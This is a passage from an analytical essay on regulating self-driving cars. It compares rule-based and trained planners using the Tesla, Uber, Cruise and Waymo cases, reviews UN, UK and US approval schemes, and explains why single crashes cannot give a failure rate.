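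In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Several of the red-light cases happened at the same junction in Maryland. The agency noted that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there, but did not explain what Tesla had changed. The company could have retrained the network, corrected map data or added a rule, and an auditor would want to know which, because each could have different side effects. Uber's repairs were easier to assess because NTSB published each one.

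The Tesla case cannot be compared cleanly with the Uber and Cruise cases, because a supervising driver can prevent a crash or fail to, and the public record has no second-by-second account of what the network detected and planned. A fair comparison would need an equally detailed investigation of a crash in which a trained planner was clearly in control.

### What approval rules ask for

The main approval schemes require evidence that the car is safe and let the company choose the planner. They do not require driving logic that people can read, although regulators could.

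The UN regulation on automated driving systems centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must also have an organised process for managing safety, which the authorities audit. Physical tests check some of the manufacturer's claims, and monitoring continues once the cars are on the road. The cars must store data that investigators can use after an incident.

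Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring or controlling it. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. This offence addresses the kind of problem that California's regulators had with Cruise. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

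The United States relies more on action after the fact. When NTSB reported in 2019 on the Uber crash, NHTSA had no required safety standard for automated driving systems. It invited companies to publish a self-assessment covering 12 topics, including data recording and behaviour after a crash, but did not require or approve these assessments. Uber published its first about seven months after the crash. Arizona required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but had no process for verifying it. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars carried an operator.

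Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA began investigating the collision with a child near a school after receiving such a report, but it opened its first school-bus investigation after media coverage. Crash reports are unlikely to reveal that a car illegally passed a bus if it didn't hit anyone. States can also withhold or suspend permits, as California did with Cruise.

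A safety case could have exposed Uber's one-second pause even if nobody had read the code. To justify the pause, Uber would have needed evidence that an operator could notice a hazard and take over in about a second, with no alert when the pause began. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Cruise would have had to show that its collision detection could locate a person lying too close to the car for its lidar to detect.

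Readable logic makes a safety case easier to write and to challenge. A reviewer can go through a collision protocol line by line and ask what happens if each input is wrong. The developer of a trained planner has to rely more on tests, monitoring and limits around the network. Approval rules allow both kinds of evidence, so the value of readable logic depends on whether reviewers get to see it.

### Companies, experts and their interests

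Companies tend to favour rules that suit the systems they sell. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, would gain if regulators built their rules around its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. Researchers at the company want regulators to set the model's constants, and argue that society should agree on what counts as safe driving before a crash instead of disputing it afterwards. Their proposal limits what a car may do but does not require the whole planner to be readable, so it would also permit a trained planner that stays within those limits.

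Tesla has argued for the opposite approach. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, has said that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. This matches the experience of researchers who had to choose a weight for passing pedestrians or a rank for crossing a solid line. But Tesla has a commercial interest in this argument, because it has already given up most of its written driving code, and a rule requiring readable logic would threaten its main driver-assistance product.

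Koopman faults the learned prediction that let Cruise's car accelerate towards a pedestrian, the hand-coded response that moved it after the impact, and the company's procedures for handling the crash. He calls for changes to all three, so his criticism does not clearly favour either rule-based planners or trained policies. He worked from reports that Cruise had commissioned and depended on what the company chose to release, but he was free to ask questions that its consultants had left out of scope.

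### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The Uber and Cruise crashes were severe, led to political pressure and produced long public reports, so they are not a random sample of incidents. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into the Uber car. A study of the Tempe crash alone would give a distorted picture of how often Uber's planner was at fault.

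Faults in written rules may also be overrepresented in crash reports because they are easier to describe. An investigator can state in one sentence that software discarded an object's history when its label changed. If a trained planner makes a comparable mistake, the report may record only that the car failed to anticipate a pedestrian. Readers could then overestimate the share of crashes caused by rules.

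A rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain, even when the mileage is known. Cruise had its first pedestrian injury after about 5 million miles. If such injuries occur at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 1.4 million, a more than hundredfold difference.

Waymo's 12 citations are also hard to turn into a rate. The recall filing does not state how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus, and the number of citations depends partly on how closely police and school districts were watching. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing omits those figures too. Comparing rule-based and trained planners would require counts of failures and encounters from cars driving similar roads under similar supervision, and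 enough disclosure to establish which kind of planner was in control.
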